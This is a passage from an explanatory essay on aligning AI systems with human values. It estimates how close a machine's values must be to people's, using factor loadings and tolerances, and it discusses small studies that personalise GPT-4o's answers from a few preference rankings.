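Higher loadings would help, but at ±0.1 they would have to be about 0.9985 for an even chance of success with correct factors. The average main loading in published studies was 0.32, according to the review mentioned earlier. Measurement error lowers that figure, so 0.7 may be a reasonable guess for the stable part of people's answers. This roughly matches the retest example, where the factor accounted for a little over half of an item's stable variation.

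One could argue that a row with a wide tolerance is the most realistic, based on how much people differ. If the standard deviation of 1 describes these differences, a randomly chosen person has only a 5% chance of meeting all ten requirements at ±1, but a 69% chance at ±2. Anyone who thinks that most of their fellow citizens have acceptable values must therefore accept a tolerance close to ±2 or wider in this example.

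However, people may tolerate a neighbour's values because the neighbour has little power and others can object. They might want a much closer match from a system that acts for everyone. The example also assumes that the machine's residuals are no larger than people's. On features where people hardly differ, the machine's residuals could be many times larger. If their spread were ten times that of people's residuals, a tolerance of ±2 would be as strict as ±0.2 is in the example, and the chance of success with correct factors would fall from 95% to about 3 in 10 million.

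Surveys can estimate the spread among people, but they can't measure the tolerance or the machine's errors. Researchers would have to ask people which departures from the ideal they would refuse to accept in order to find the tolerance. To find the errors, researchers would have to train systems repeatedly and check whether those that got one value right also got the others right.

### Describing differences and adapting to a person

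A few factors are more useful when the shared requirements have already been met and the task is to adjust to one person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a system that learns a set of features and keeps them fixed for everyone. A new user ranks a few dozen pairs of examples, and the system estimates only how much weight that user gives each feature. Learning a whole reward model for each user would take far more data.

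Shenfeld and colleagues tried a similar method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer picked the better answer in 15 pairs, and the system used these choices to estimate their personal weights. In another 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred a personalised answer to the default answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging for a small study with real people, but Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal weights in their larger datasets.

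GPT-4o could already write fluent answers and had been trained on general human preferences before any volunteer took part. The 15 choices were needed only to identify which kind of competent answer each person liked. Similarly, if every flat on a list has running water, a landlord can decide which one to show a tenant first by where the tenant's preference falls between lively and peaceful.
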